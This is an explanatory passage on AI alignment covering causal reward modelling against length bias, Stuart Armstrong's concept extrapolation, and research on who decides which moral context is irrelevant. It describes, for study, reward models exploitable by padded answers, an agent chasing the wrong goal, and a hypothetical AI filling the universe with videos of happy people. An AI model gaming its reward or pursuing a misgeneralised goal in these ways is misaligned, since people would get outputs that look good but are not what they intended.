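Raters approve 80 percent of the long answers and 40 percent of the short ones, so a reward model that is bad at recognizing mistakes will learn to reward length. But the author's expertise causes both the length and the correctness. Length itself doesn't cause approval here, so padding a mistaken answer would not get it approved.

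In causal reward modelling, developers try to score an answer only by the features that make it good. They first diagram what influences what, with arrows from expertise to length and correctness, and from correctness to approval. They then estimate how changing one feature while holding the others fixed would affect an answer's rating, either by editing answers or by comparing otherwise similar ones. Finally, they train the reward model to respond to correctness and not to length.

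Removing length makes the reward model less accurate if it still can't recognize mistakes. By classifying long answers as correct and short ones as mistaken, it would be right about 140 of the 200 answers. Without length, it can do no better than classify every answer as correct, which is right for only 120. Removing a spurious feature makes the reward model harder to exploit but may also make it less accurate on ordinary answers.

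Developers can't tell from a causal diagram alone which influences to keep. In the earlier example, raters preferred longer answers, so an accurate causal model of their ratings would include length as a cause. To remove that influence, developers have to decide that raters are wrong to care about length, which is a judgement about what makes an answer good.

### Concept extrapolation

Matched pairs, penalties and causal diagrams all require someone to identify the spurious feature beforehand. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method that would let an AI detect some of these features itself. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when the concepts that define an AI's goal break down as its understanding or its situation changes.

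His example is an AI that learns from pictures of people. Those who are smiling have the word "happy" written on their picture, and the others have the word "sad". At first the expression and the word always match, so the AI doesn't need to distinguish between them. Then it learns to change the text and can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Concept extrapolation would deal with this in four steps:

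1. The AI learns a goal from labelled examples in which several features always occur together.
2. It meets new, unlabelled examples in which these features come apart.
3. It works out several goals that fit the old labels, such as one based on expressions and one based on the text.
4. It finds out which of them people meant, for instance by asking, before it acts on any.

The coin-run agent could do the same when it first saw a coin in the middle of a level. It would form two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person's answer to one question would show which was right. Even with 500 possible goals, nine questions would be enough if each answer ruled out half of the remaining goals and the right one was on the list.

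Deciding which features to list is also a problem. Armstrong describes images that show one digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. An AI could also classify the images by the upper left curve of a zero, or by any of hundreds of other details. Armstrong thinks unlabelled data can help. If the AI is given many images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits are worth distinguishing. If it is given images in which the left and right halves of a digit vary independently, it should distinguish those instead. The AI might still not encounter cases where the features that matter vary independently until it is already acting in the world.

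Armstrong is optimistic about some harder cases. An AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, because this goal fits its training perfectly. He believes that for an AI that understands the world well, a goal about actual people being happy would be among the next simplest candidates, so people could rule out the videos and get something close to what they wanted. He says he hasn't proved this. He and his colleagues had an image-based benchmark and still hoped to extend their work to agents that act.

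Armstrong also gives a moral example. The American founders wrote that all men are created equal, and later generations extended the idea to votes for women. Armstrong regards this as a successful extrapolation even though it contradicts what the founders intended. Someone could instead have extended their words while keeping the limits they took for granted. We call the first extension a success because we think a person's sex is irrelevant to whether they should vote, and an AI could not have learned that from the original sentence or from data about the founders.

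### Who decides what is irrelevant

Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". They removed stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. This was sensible, but it required them to make a moral judgement before they could measure anything.

Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to how much context affects their moral choices, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting that activity. They suggest that a legal system might need to be less sensitive to personal relationships, and a personal assistant more sensitive. Developers who use this method still have to decide how much context should count.

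Mazeika and colleagues would give such decisions to a citizens' assembly, a representative group of people who discuss a question and try to agree. They simulated an assembly with members based on United States census data, then trained a model to share its preferences. The training reduced the model's political bias, and its effects carried over to new situations. Using an assembly is fairer than leaving such decisions to a few developers or to accidents in the training data. But an assembly drawn from one country might well give extra weight to that country's citizens, and a model that learned its preferences perfectly would then treat nationality as relevant.
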